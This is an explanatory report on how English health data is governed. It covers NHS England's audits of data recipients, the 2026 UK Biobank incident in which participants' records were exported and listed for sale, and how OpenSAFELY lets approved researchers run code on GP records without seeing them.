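NHS England's auditors sort their findings into several classes. An agreement nonconformity means the recipient has failed to meet a term of its contract or agreement. An organisation nonconformity means the recipient has broken its own rules, and an observation is a problem that could become a nonconformity. The auditors also rate the overall risk as low, medium, high or critical, taking into account the type of data.

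The table covers 23 audits with reports dated between June 2025 and July 2026. NHS England also audited other recipients in this period, including MAC Clinical. The second column shows the number of agreement nonconformities only. "Review due" means the audit team planned a further review, and "internal" means another NHS England team was to check the corrections.

| Recipient and date of audit | Number | Among the findings | Risk | Follow-up |
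|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Fiscal Studies, Sept 2024 | 6 | Used data after agreement ended | Medium, then low | All closed |
| Leeds university and hospitals, Nov 2024 | 8 | No evidence of approval for 17 outputs | Medium | Review due |
| Newcastle (heart surgery trial), Jan–Feb 2025 | 5 | Staff kept access they didn't need | Medium, then low | All closed |
| Manchester University hospitals, Mar 2025 | 3 | Student had access against the terms | Medium, then low | All closed |
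| South East London care board, Sept 2025 | 3 | No contract shown with a processor | Medium, then low | Closed, but DPIA not updated |
| Hull hospitals, Apr–May 2026 | 4 | File-access logging not switched on | Medium | Review due |
| Oxford (bowel cancer), May 2026 | 5 | Data processed outside the UK | Medium | Review due |
| North Central London care board, Mar 2024 | 0 | Outside staff missing from agreement | Low | All closed |
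| Oxford (COVID-19), May 2024 | 1 | Two users outside the permitted group | Low | All closed |
| Our Future Health, Dec 2024 | 3 | No scheduled review of some privileged access | Low | One open |
| UK Biobank, Mar 2025 | 2 | Weak proof of destruction by other users | Low | Internal |
| Cambridge (EPIC study), Apr–May 2025 | 0 | No security assessments | Low | Internal |
| Evidera for AstraZeneca, June 2025 | 1 | Used platform after contract expired | Low | Internal |
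| Home Office, June 2025 | 1 | Missing destruction certificate | Low | Closed |
| IQVIA, July 2025 | 2 | No audit records from before June 2025 | Low | Internal |
| Manchester and East Anglia, Sept–Oct 2025 | 0 | Destruction certificate still to supply | Low | No review needed |
| York, Oct 2025 | 2 | Changed committee's rules without approval | Low | Internal |
| Cambridge (kidney trial), Oct 2025 | 0 | Processor missing from agreement | Low | Internal |
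| Newcastle (patient choice), Nov 2025 | 0 | Needed a special tool to destroy data | Low | Internal |
| Bristol, Jan 2026 | 1 | Changed policy without telling NHS England | Low | Internal |
| Cambridge (heartburn), Jan 2026 | 1 | No contract shown between two suppliers | Low | Internal |
| Beamtree, May 2026 | 3 | Record downloads missing from agreement | Low | Internal |
| Leeds (childhood cancer), June 2026 | 1 | Breach procedure left out NHS England | Low | Internal |

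Eighteen of the 23 recipients had broken at least one term, and there were 52 agreement nonconformities in all. Seven recipients started with a medium rating, 16 with a low rating, and none with a high or critical rating.

Roughly a third of the 52 audit findings concern who was using the data, where, when or for what. Most of the rest are about documents, training and technical security. One of these, which seems unlikely to worry patients, came from Cambridge's heartburn programme, where NHS England wanted to see the contract between a supplier and Amazon's cloud business and learned that Amazon doesn't offer bespoke agreements.

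Some of the paperwork matters because it is the only record of an approval. The Leeds project ran on NHS England's secure data environment, the NHS's name for a trusted research environment (TRE), where approved researchers analyse data in place and don't receive a copy. A management group was supposed to authorise the work, but NHS England found no formal minutes for the previous two years. It also found that an authorised approver had given nine people access outside the formal process. The university told the auditors that video recordings of the meetings existed but didn't share the relevant parts. For the one project still running, the auditors received minutes from May 2022 that recorded a detailed discussion but no decision.

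Four users at Leeds had also requested 17 outputs, and there was no evidence that the group had authorised the work. These were summary figures with small numbers removed, so the privacy risk was probably slight. But nobody could show that the approval step had worked as the agreement required.

### Access that outlasted its permission

An agreement with an end date should be safer than open-ended permission if someone acts on the date. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economics research institute, had a data sharing agreement that ended on 30 November 2023. When NHS England audited the institute ten months later, the institute had continued to use the data, though only for the projects in the old agreement. NHS England had noticed this only when the institute applied to amend the agreement. A new agreement was in place from April 2025.

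Evidera, a research company working for AstraZeneca, did something similar on a smaller scale. Its contract for the secure data environment expired on 31 March 2025, and NHS England found that Evidera's staff had logged in and requested outputs after that date. NHS England recorded this as a failure to keep to the contract and rated the risk low. NHS England hosts the platform and could have closed the accounts on 1 April. The audit is evidence against standing access, and equally against relying on expiry dates that are not enforced automatically.

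Individuals keep access in the same way. In the Newcastle heart surgery trial, NHS England found that staff who no longer needed the data could still open it, and that one person outside the permitted territory had been given access. It found no sign that any of them had used this access, and Newcastle removed it during the audit. Leeds had four accounts that nobody had used for six months. In 2024, NHS England found that two people using the data in an Oxford project on COVID-19 were not employees of the university specified in the agreement.

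Our Future Health, a large health research programme, chose a more promising remedy than another reminder to managers. Some of its staff have privileged access, which lets them do things on its systems that ordinary users can't. On many systems this access expired automatically unless somebody renewed it, but on others nobody had scheduled a review. The programme checked those accounts by hand, found no misuse, and told NHS England that automatic expiry would cover all the relevant systems by the end of 2025. It also started a daily check for dormant accounts.

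Agreements can also go out of date. The agreement NHS England reviewed for the Leeds childhood cancer register named a research platform and a processor that the university no longer planned to use. Cambridge's kidney trial had a processor missing from its agreement, and the engineers who would support its computers were outside the permitted territory. NHS England classed these as observations, perhaps because the hospital had not yet stored the data there. According to NHS England, staff at North Central London on honorary contracts, which give outsiders some of the status of employees, were using data under an agreement that didn't mention them.

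All of this looks like busy organisations changing staff, suppliers and plans faster than they update their contracts, rather than spying on patients. It still weakens control, because NHS England approved a different arrangement from the one in use.

### Missing logs

Detecting improper access depends on logs, and several recipients couldn't produce them. Hull's hospitals were using machine learning to study how diabetes affects survival in people with heart disease. NHS England asked for records of who had opened files on the server, but there were none because nobody had turned logging on. Access also didn't follow the agreement's requirements, and the hospitals hadn't done a data protection impact assessment. An initial screening had concluded that they didn't need one, but they were reconsidering this.

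In Manchester, the agreement limited access to regular employees, but the university had given a PhD student access. The university said the student never used it. That may well be true, but NHS England noted that the logs that could have confirmed it had passed their retention date. IQVIA, whose tool removes identifiers on NHS England's data platform, also receives hospital data for its commercial services. When NHS England audited IQVIA in July 2025, the company had no audit records of how people had used its analysis software before June. The Institute for Fiscal Studies had not kept its security logs for as long as it should have.

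York had access logs, but file auditing was turned off. NHS England only suggested that the university might improve this, whereas Hull's missing log was a nonconformity.

These gaps weaken a reassuring statement in the original audit reports, that the recipient "confirmed" it was using the data only for the agreed purposes. Hull confirmed this too, but without file-access logs, neither Hull nor the auditors had a good way to check whether every member of staff had kept to those purposes. In the model from earlier, s, the share of the log that an auditor reads, was zero.

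### Oxford and the organisations further along

In May 2026 NHS England held a four-day video audit of a bowel cancer project at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Population Health. The researchers combine a dozen pseudonymised NHS datasets covering subjects such as radiotherapy, cancer drugs and hospital stays. Their agreement lets them pass data to other organisations under sub-licences.

The auditors found that data had been processed outside the UK, the only territory the agreement allowed, and that nobody had notified NHS England. Oxford corrected this before the auditors finished. NHS England did not publish the country, the amount of data or how long the processing lasted, so outsiders cannot easily tell how serious it was.

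Three of the other four nonconformities concerned the sub-licensees. Oxford was supposed to audit them and publish the results, but it had no programme for doing so. It did not publish a register of sub-licensees. Its training requirements for them met neither the agreement nor the university's own policy. The fourth nonconformity was that Oxford had spread its record of how it processed the data over several documents. The auditors added that the minutes of the committee approving sub-licensees contained little detail about each approval.

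The missing audits seem more serious than the data that went abroad, a problem Oxford could fix within days. NHS England has a contract with Oxford and can inspect it, but relies on Oxford to inspect the sub-licensees. When Oxford doesn't, NHS England has to trust the sub-licensees to follow the rules, and without a public register patients can't find out who they are. NHS England rated the risk as medium, and nothing in its findings suggests that a sub-licensee misused data, but that is weak evidence when nobody has carried out the audits.

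The same Oxford department stores the main copy of UK Biobank's data. UK Biobank also passes NHS data to researchers who sign a transfer agreement, and NHS England tried to check this sharing directly in its 2025 audit. It randomly sampled 25 sub-licensees from a list UK Biobank supplied, making sure to include several types, such as researchers abroad and those who had downloaded data. All 25 had gone through UK Biobank's approval process. Nineteen had filed their latest annual report, and the auditors accepted the explanations for the other six.

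The auditors carefully checked documents that UK Biobank held, but they did not examine the 25 organisations' computers. They noticed that a sub-licensee could declare its data destroyed without saying how, or where the copies had been.

Beamtree's software let its hospital customers download their own patients' records. Beamtree had discussed this function with NHS England when it applied, but the agreement did not include it. It is hard to identify any harm, since each hospital would be getting back information about its own patients, but the agreement still failed to limit what the system could do.

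### Telling NHS England about breaches

Recipients have to tell NHS England immediately if they discover a breach involving its data. Between audits, it depends largely on these reports.

Some breaches may go unreported because nobody notices them or because staff don't realise they must report them. Six of NHS England's 23 audits found that the recipient's incident procedures did not properly include the duty to tell NHS England at once. The six recipients were UK Biobank, Our Future Health, Hull, Beamtree, Cambridge's kidney trial and the Leeds childhood cancer register. Staff might have remembered the duty anyway, but someone dealing with a breach is likely to follow the written procedure.

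### What an audit can miss

All 23 audits used remote interviews. NHS England warns in its reports that it sees only a sample of a recipient's activities and that auditors on a video call can't see some of the controls they would check on site. Many audits were also narrow in scope. In its audit of Newcastle's study of patient choice, NHS England checked only how the university used the data and planned to destroy it, so the lack of findings about access doesn't show that access was properly controlled.

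As far as outsiders can tell, the 23 audited recipients were not chosen at random. If NHS England picks the ones it worries about, the audits overstate how common problems are. But even a random sample of this size could miss serious problems that were fairly common. If one recipient in eight deserved a high or critical rating, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.875²³) that a random sample of 23 included none of them.

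Some audits found few or no problems. At the arthritis register run by Manchester and East Anglia, NHS England found no nonconformities and asked only for a certificate proving that some data had been deleted. At Cambridge's EPIC study, a decades-long project on diet and cancer, it recorded one failing, that the university hadn't done security assessments its own policy required. Recipients also tend to correct the problems auditors find. NHS England had published follow-up reviews for seven of the 23, and all four that were first rated medium had dropped to low.

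The reports on the seven reviews came between nine months and two years after the original audits. NHS England can also close a point before the work is finished. It closed one about South East London's DPIA although the care board had not managed to update it, and told the board to prioritise the update when it had the staff.

### Getting the data back

NHS England can stop sending new data at any time, but data it has already sent is harder to recover because the copy is on another organisation's computers and in its backups. Beamtree's backups could last seven years and Hull's 60 days.

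NHS England therefore asks for a certificate of destruction. The London School of Economics, a data processor for the Home Office, destroyed its data in June 2024, but NHS England still had no certificate when it audited the Home Office a year later. The LSE then supplied one. Newcastle's patient choice study hadn't yet had to destroy its data, and the auditors said it would need a specialist tool to do so properly within the 28 days its contract allowed.

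A deletion certificate is a signed statement that the recipient has deleted the copies it knows about. The certificate can't cover a file that a researcher saved elsewhere and forgot, or one that a sub-licensee kept.

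## UK Biobank: approved researchers, unchecked exports and the 2026 sale listings

By April 2026, UK Biobank, one of the recipients in NHS England's audits, had relied for more than a decade on researchers' promises to delete its data. On 14 April, an unnamed researcher emailed the charity about a listing that offered records about its volunteers for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese website where people sell things to each other. Nobody seems to have obtained the records by hacking.

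UK Biobank's volunteers had consented, unlike most of the patients in the earlier cases. Between 2006 and 2010, about 500,000 people visited assessment centres, answered questions about their lives and gave biological samples. They agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health through their medical records, and to let university and company researchers anywhere in the world use the data for health research in the public interest. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have done so, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026).

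### From downloads to a platform

The fullest account of the access rules and the incident is a report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June, written by an oversight committee of the charity's board. UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012. It checked the institution and the people on the project, read a summary of the planned research, and then let the team download pseudonymised records. The institution signed a material transfer agreement, a contract that required it to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. As under NHS England's agreements, the team then had standing access to its own copy.

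The approvals became broader over time. At first, a team requested specific data to answer a question stated in advance. When genetic data became available in 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank began to accept exploratory projects too, and gave them more general datasets. UK Biobank's ethics approval covered researchers, so they did not need their own. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, an ethics committee gave that approval in April 2021 and was due to review it five years later.

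The genome sequences of all the participants take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), too much to send to every team, so UK Biobank put them on a cloud platform that it opened to all researchers in September 2021. Researchers could analyse the sequences there but not download them. They could still download almost everything else, including diagnoses and questionnaire answers.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all its data and stopped nearly all new downloads. About 200 institutions hold exemptions, which UK Biobank introduced after medical imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received downloads, and the about 3,000 still running could keep their copies until the projects ended.

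### How records left as results

To enforce the new rule, UK Biobank marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable, first in new projects' workspaces and then, by the end of August 2024, in thousands of existing ones. But researchers have to take something away with them, because journals expect tables and charts. The platform therefore let them download files they had made themselves, and this is how records could get out:

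1. UK Biobank put a file of participants' records in a project's workspace and marked it non-downloadable.
2. Someone logged in, modified the records and saved them as a new file.
3. The platform treated the new file as the team's own results, which anyone on the project could download.
4. The person downloaded it, and neither a member of staff nor a program checked whether it held records about individuals.

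The block applied to particular files rather than to the information in them, which was what needed protecting. Otherwise, UK Biobank relied on training and a rule against passing off records as results. The American company that runs the platform sent alerts about unusual downloads, but only after the downloads had happened.

UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, a set of principles for research access that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. It interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications. The campaign group medConfidential objects in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* that the official definition requires someone to screen and approve outputs. The objection is serious because a journal article on heart disease doesn't show what else the team took off the platform. A month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4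 UK Biobank* (2026) had already described the platform as a claimed TRE "seemingly without output checking".

UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that researchers would not get GP records on the platform until output checks were in place, and it was already specifying an automated system. Meanwhile, it left the hospital diagnoses and everything else available without checks, explaining that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. That would be roughly one checker for every 360 of the 28,582 researchers on its mailing list in April 2026.

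A cruder check might have been practical. A program could have held back very large tables for a person to review, but this would also have stopped many legitimate files, because genetic studies produce tables with millions of rows, one for each genetic variant. It could also have searched for the codes that stand in for participants' names, although someone who knew about the search could have deleted the codes first. Still, UK Biobank was already running daily automated searches for participant data on public websites, and it isn't obvious why it couldn't have run similar searches on files leaving its own platform.

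### The listings

After the tip, UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 Xianyu listings that mentioned the study, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three seemed to offer records about individuals. On 25 April a second unnamed researcher wrote about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells training in data analysis, and the committee treated this as a fourth instance.

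| Instance | On offer | Project involved | Explanation by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records on all 500,000 participants, with diagnosis codes | Second Xiangya Hospital | Unregistered postgraduate used a colleague's login |
| 2 | Code for extracting protein data, with a screenshot of participant codes | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | None for the screenshot |
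| 3 | A table with some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | Unregistered temporary employee used a researcher's account |
| 4 | Training materials with a screenshot of data | Soochow University | Still under investigation |

In the second instance, the lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, looked at the dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed, and traced the dataset to another project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the codes in the seller's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, and nobody has explained how the seller got them.

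The minister who announced the incident told MPs that it was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation, a phrase that a critic in the House of Lords later quoted against the government (Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026)). The committee's account only partly supports that description. UK Biobank had approved the hospitals, but in the first and third instances it had never approved the person who downloaded the data, and its rules forbade the export.

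UK Biobank runs background checks on every researcher who registers, but in these two instances someone other than the researcher it had checked used the account. A longer application form or another committee would not have helped, because the research project was not the problem. UK Biobank had also introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, but a researcher can share both with a colleague. The hospitals' explanations, as the committee reports them, leave it unclear whether the account holders knew that others were using their accounts.

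### What UK Biobank could find out

UK Biobank already paid a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, but its monitoring missed all the listings. The committee's independent risk expert wrote that without the anonymous tip the charity might not have known about the sale. The committee also does not mention any alert from the platform when the files left it.

Tracing the data was much easier than noticing that it had gone. UK Biobank can compare a sample of records with its own systems to work out which project received them, and it had written to three institutions within three days of the tip. Staff posed as a buyer to get screenshots from the first seller. But a match identifies a project, which may involve dozens of people in several hospitals.

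UK Biobank had to ask the hospitals who had taken the data. The committee warned that its description was "heavily reliant on assurances/accounts from the institutions", which it had little chance to verify independently. It also did not know who the sellers were or their motives. A hospital that blames one junior person who was never on the register may be telling the truth, but it also has an obvious reason to say so if it wants to keep its other projects.

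According to the lead researcher of the Second Xiangya project, the postgraduate exported the records from the platform. But the project had been running for several years and also held an old download of the data, from before the platform became the default. If the records came from that copy, no output check would have stopped the sale. The committee's statement that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once checks are in place therefore depends partly on the hospital's account. Audit logs might settle the question. UK Biobank had obtained logs going back to mid-2024 and started to review them, but it warned that they might be incomplete, and the June report contains no findings from them.

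The belief that nobody bought the data is also in some doubt. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that the government had spoken to the vendor, which did not believe anyone had bought the data through the three listings. But UK Biobank's own contractor obtained an extract of real records through one of them, so at least one seller could deliver. Xianyu doesn't carry the data itself, so buyers would have received it by some other route.

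### Earlier leaks through published code

Participants' records had been appearing online by accident for years. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded the data along with the code. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. From July to December 2025, it sent 80 legal notices to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

The number of notices doesn't measure the number of exposures, because one notice can cover several postings and a researcher who removes a file when asked may never prompt a notice. medConfidential puts the total at more than 500 postings and says UK Biobank has admitted to them, but doesn't explain how they were counted. Removing a file from GitHub doesn't delete copies that other people have already made.

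Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, wrote to participants in March 2026 after The Guardian reported on these postings. Collins (2026) described new training, a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it, and the daily searches. He also told participants, a month before the tip about Xianyu arrived, that UK Biobank saw no "cause for any concern".

### Whether anyone could recognise a participant

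UK Biobank says its records are very hard to connect to a person. It removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and rare occupations, and blurs the faces in brain scans. It gives locations only as areas, such as a one-kilometre square, or a ten-kilometre square where few people live. Collins wrote in the March letter that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The Guardian did find one participant's record, but she had given the newspaper details of her health, so Collins did not regard this as a failure.

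The Guardian's test was ethical because the participant cooperated, but others could use the same method without consent, since relatives, former partners and employers often know the same sort of details. Rocher and Morley argue that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification and that UK Biobank has played down the exposures. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) goes further and claims that anyone who knows anything about a person can read the rest of that person's health record.

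That is an exaggeration, since knowing only that a participant is a woman leaves about 250,000 records. But a few more facts can be enough to identify her. Suppose a colleague also knows her age and the year she had an operation that one participant in 1,000 has had. If ages are spread evenly over 30 years, her age leaves about 8,300 records and the operation leaves about eight. If those operations are spread over ten years, the year leaves about one. The colleague can then read everything else in that record.

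These proportions are made up for illustration. The colleague would also need to know that she had joined UK Biobank, because otherwise the one matching record could easily be a stranger's. Needing to know this helps protect her from a criminal on another continent, but does little to protect her from her family.

The committee put the record so far at fewer than one re-identification in 500,000 people over 14 years. This counts only the cases UK Biobank has heard about, and someone who looked up a former spouse's psychiatric history would be unlikely to report it. The committee also acknowledged that hard evidence on the risk was lacking, and recommended outside research that takes the latest AI models into account. It worried, too, that researchers could train a model on participants' records and that someone could later prompt the model to reproduce them. A person checking outputs could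 easily spot a table of patients, but would see a trained model only as a very large file of numbers.

### Closing the platform

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April. Three days later, at the government's request, it suspended access for all researchers worldwide. It started to shut down the platform at 10:45 am, shortly before Murray's statement to MPs, and emailed researchers at 12:15 pm. The shutdown interrupted analyses that were still running.

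According to the email, the platform was expected to be available again in the first part of May, but it stayed closed much longer. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects that the closure had put at risk. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins promised not to charge them for interrupted analyses or for storage during the closure, and to extend their projects and computing credits.

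UK Biobank seems to have had no safe alternative to shutting out tens of thousands of people over the conduct of a few, harsh as that looks. It had never checked exports, so it couldn't quickly tell which other projects had taken records out. With output checks, it might have been able to suspend a handful of hospitals and let everyone else keep working.

The closure cut off access quickly, but only to data on the platform. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still held old downloads, which they must delete by April 2027. Around 700 institutions had never confirmed deletion, even though their agreements had ended. The committee recommended that UK Biobank get these confirmations and audit some of them, starting with the riskiest. The transfer agreement already gave UK Biobank the right to do such audits.

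Many participants learned of the incident from the news because UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to publish anything before the minister spoke. Over the next two weeks, UK Biobank sent about 313,000 emails and 112,000 letters. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw and 158 of them, about one in 2,700 of those contacted, had confirmed their withdrawal. Earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

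The small number of withdrawals suggests that most participants still want the research to continue, or at least did not feel strongly enough to leave. Most of those who confirmed their withdrawal chose full withdrawal, which ends all future use of their data except in copies that have already leaked.

### The terms of reopening

In the summer UK Biobank announced that it would reopen the platform in stages from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, set out the plan:

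1. Researchers can analyse data on the platform but cannot download any results.
2. Later in 2026, staff check results by hand before release, with limited capacity.
3. By early 2027, an automated system checks results, so that researchers can take all of them away.

All projects get six extra months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts must give assurance that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must also be satisfied, and each project and institution must be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions. The last condition gives UK Biobank leverage over institutions that had ignored its reminders, because a university that wants its current projects back has to account for its old ones.

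The dates have slipped repeatedly. In April, UK Biobank expected the automated checks around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The summary of the committee's report gave early 2027, but under the report's detailed timetable developers would finish the part that assesses the files between April and June 2027. UK Biobank's contract notice for the outside security review, *Security Review following a data incident* (2026), came out only on 9 July. In mid-September, researchers were still asking on the charity's website when they could log in.

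On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By 26 November the University of Manchester was inviting researchers, in *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they would be able to take off the platform. The invitation gives no date when they could log in.

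People with no current project will wait longer. UK Biobank aimed to accept new applications again in late 2026, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release of new data in the first half of 2027.

### Disagreement over the review and the remedy

medConfidential called the committee's report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day and no other staff, and UK Biobank's own top lawyer served as its secretary. It did not examine Yale University, which, according to medConfidential, the minister had also named in Parliament as having broken the rules. The campaigners want most of the board and all of the current leadership to resign.

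The complaint about independence has force because one of the two committee members who conducted the interviews chairs UK Biobank's Access Committee, which reviews applications to use the data. He was therefore helping to judge a system he was partly responsible for. medConfidential is a little unfair, though, in suggesting that readers must look elsewhere to learn about the accidental postings. The committee described how they happen, although it gave no total. It also published the figure of 700 unconfirmed deletions, which it would have left out if its aim were purely public relations.

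Researchers have defended both the study and the remedy. One, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with experts' views, said UK Biobank was one of only a few datasets in the world with such power to improve human health. The same researcher thought the most important change was to keep participants' records on the platform and stop people downloading them, though that had been UK Biobank's policy since 2024. The change is that a person or program will now check what leaves the platform.

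The case for the platform is still strong because, as the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service* points out, once data has left a controlled environment people can copy and combine it beyond the reach of monitoring or enforcement. But *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), in Nature, warns that even secure platforms cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and sanctions. Output checks cannot stop a user from photographing records on the screen, for instance. OpenSAFELY, an English platform, prevents this by not showing researchers the records.

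Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, used the UK Biobank incident to argue that reviewing researchers before they get access is not enough, and that oversight should also continue for as long as they have the data. Inoue wants institutions to answer for what happens to data after approval, with audit logs as one of the tools.

Every institution on a UK Biobank project must file an annual report confirming that it is keeping to its agreement and that everyone with access is on the register. The committee's report calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. But institutions report on themselves, and only once a year. A lead researcher who doesn't know that a student has borrowed a colleague's password would file an inaccurate report in good faith.

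## OpenSAFELY: running approved code without seeing the records

OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment for GP data in England. Researchers who use it never open a patient's record. They write a program, send it to the computers that hold the records, and get back tables and charts. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine developed the platform for research on COVID-19, and NHS England runs the service.

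The records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two largest suppliers of GP record systems. Together they hold records for more than 99% of people in England (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024, *OpenSAFELY*). The research database contains pseudonymised diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, linked to hospital and death records, but leaves out the notes doctors type.

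OpenSAFELY treats patient records as identifiable even without names because, as with UK Biobank's data, someone who knew a few facts about a patient might be able to identify that patient's record. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and medConfidential had all objected to earlier plans for national research on GP records, but they wrote to the health secretary in support of OpenSAFELY.

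### From application to published table

In August 2026 the University of Dundee was applying to compare warfarin, an old blood thinner, with a newer class of drugs in people with chronic kidney disease. NHS England assesses the user first and then the project. Two groups advise it on each project, one that also advises on data sharing agreements and one made up of GPs. The GPs supported Dundee's application, according to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026).

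If NHS England approves the study, it will go through these steps:

1. The researchers write their code outside the secure environment and test it on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real data but describes nobody.
2. They submit the code through a website. Software sends it to the data centre and runs it on the real records, first to extract a dataset of suitable patients and then to analyse it. The researchers see neither the records nor the dataset.
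3. The website publicly logs who made the request, for which project and when.
4. The researchers view the results in Airlock, a tool inside the secure environment. They remove small numbers, explain what each file shows and ask for its release.
5. Two trained checkers independently mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file leaves only when both have approved it.
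6. NHS England approves the paper before the researchers publish it. If they later change the paper, OpenSAFELY's *Publication of results policy* requires them to apply again.

Suppose the code counts how many patients had a serious bleed. The numbers below are made up.

| Age | Warfarin, true count | Warfarin, released | Newer drugs, true count | Newer drugs, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3 | Redacted | 12 | 10 |
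| 50–69 | 41 | 40 | 68 | 70 |
| 70 and over | 96 | 95 | 152 | 150 |
| Total | 140 | 135 | 232 | 230 |

Under the rules in OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, researchers must redact any count of seven or fewer, round the rest to the nearest five, and recalculate the totals. If a table had counts of 3, 41 and 96 and the researchers hid only the 3, a reader could recover it by subtracting 41 and 96 from the total of 140.

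### What people approve and what they don't

| Step | Who decides | Unit of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | NHS England | User |
| Application | NHS England, with advice | Project |
| Running code | Nobody, though software logs it | None |
| Release | Two checkers | File |
| Publication | NHS England | Each version of a paper |

Once a project has approval, its researchers can run code for it repeatedly without asking anyone. OpenSAFELY therefore uses case-by-case approval at the start and end of the process and standing access in between, though only the researchers' programs can read the records.

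Requiring approval before each run would be awkward because researchers would have to wait for permission to try again whenever a run failed. OpenSAFELY's *Event log* for 4 to 12 September 2025 lists 25 requests, of which 11 failed. One researcher's request failed at 1:38 in the morning, and another for the same study succeeded at 9:47. A single request from a University of Bristol study of health after COVID-19 contained 904 jobs and failed after completing one of them.

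One person might have time to review every request. By 16 June 2026, the request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had reached 26,302, apparently a running count that includes internal and empty requests. At ten minutes each, approving all of them would have taken about 4,400 hours, or around 730 a year since 2020, less than half of a full-time job. But nobody could understand a request with 904 jobs in ten minutes. The approver would probably end up checking only that the researcher belonged to the project, which a computer can do.

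Standing access in the middle of the process leaves a gap, because researchers see their results in Airlock before the checkers do. Airlock blocks very large files and certain file types, but a researcher could perhaps write code that puts one person's diagnoses into a small table, then read it on the screen without requesting its release. The main protection against this is a permanent log of the code under the researcher's name.

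This log is unusually informative for research because OpenSAFELY keeps both the user's name and their code, so a reviewer can work out exactly what someone ran on the database. By contrast, NHS England's auditors found recipients of its data who couldn't show who had opened a file. Researchers can keep their code private until they publish their results or for up to 12 months after first running it on real data, so the public may have to wait to see it. By January 2024, all 59 published papers that used the platform had open code, as Nab and colleagues report, compared with under 0.5% in medical research generally.

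Publishing a log doesn't ensure that anyone reads it for signs of misuse. But other researchers have a reason to read the code if they want to reuse it, and they might notice something strange.

Openness seems to matter to the public. In 2021 three citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who heard evidence before voting, considered OpenSAFELY and two other pandemic data schemes, including the COVID-19 data store that NHS England ran on Palantir's software. The jurors generally favoured OpenSAFELY, which they judged the most transparent, trustworthy and secure of the three. The schemes were set up in an emergency, so the jurors' verdict is weaker evidence about research on other diseases.

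### How a harmless table can identify someone

OpenSAFELY follows the Five Safes, the same framework UK Biobank said it followed when it had no output check. Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes how the Oxford team used it to design the platform. Each of the five points is a question about a different part of the research:

- **Projects:** is this a proper use of the data? Applicants must show a likely public benefit.
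- **People:** will the researchers behave? They take training and sign an agreement.
- **Data:** how much does it reveal? The suppliers remove names and other direct identifiers.
- **Settings:** can anyone take records away? The code goes to the records, which don't leave the data centre.
- **Outputs:** could the results reveal somebody? Two people check them.

The output check is necessary because even a table of totals can reveal private facts about one person. The simplest case is a small count, like the three patients under 50 in the table above. If the table shows that every patient under 50 who takes warfarin for a kidney condition had a bleed, a neighbour who knows that one of the patients fits that description learns that this person had a bleed.

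The threshold used to be five. According to OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes*, this didn't work well with rounding. The smallest counts researchers could release were six and seven, which both round to 5, so anyone who saw a 5 knew the true number was one of those two. With a threshold of seven, the smallest number a reader can see is 10, which stands for anything from 8 to 12. UK LLC, another research environment, sets its threshold at ten and bans even zeros, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*.

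A table can reveal information about individuals when a count is zero or covers everyone in a group. If a table shows that all 40 men in an age band tested positive for a drug, a reader who knows one of them learns his result, even though 40 is well above any threshold. Safe Researcher Training (2025) calls this class disclosure and teaches checkers to look for it in every table of counts.

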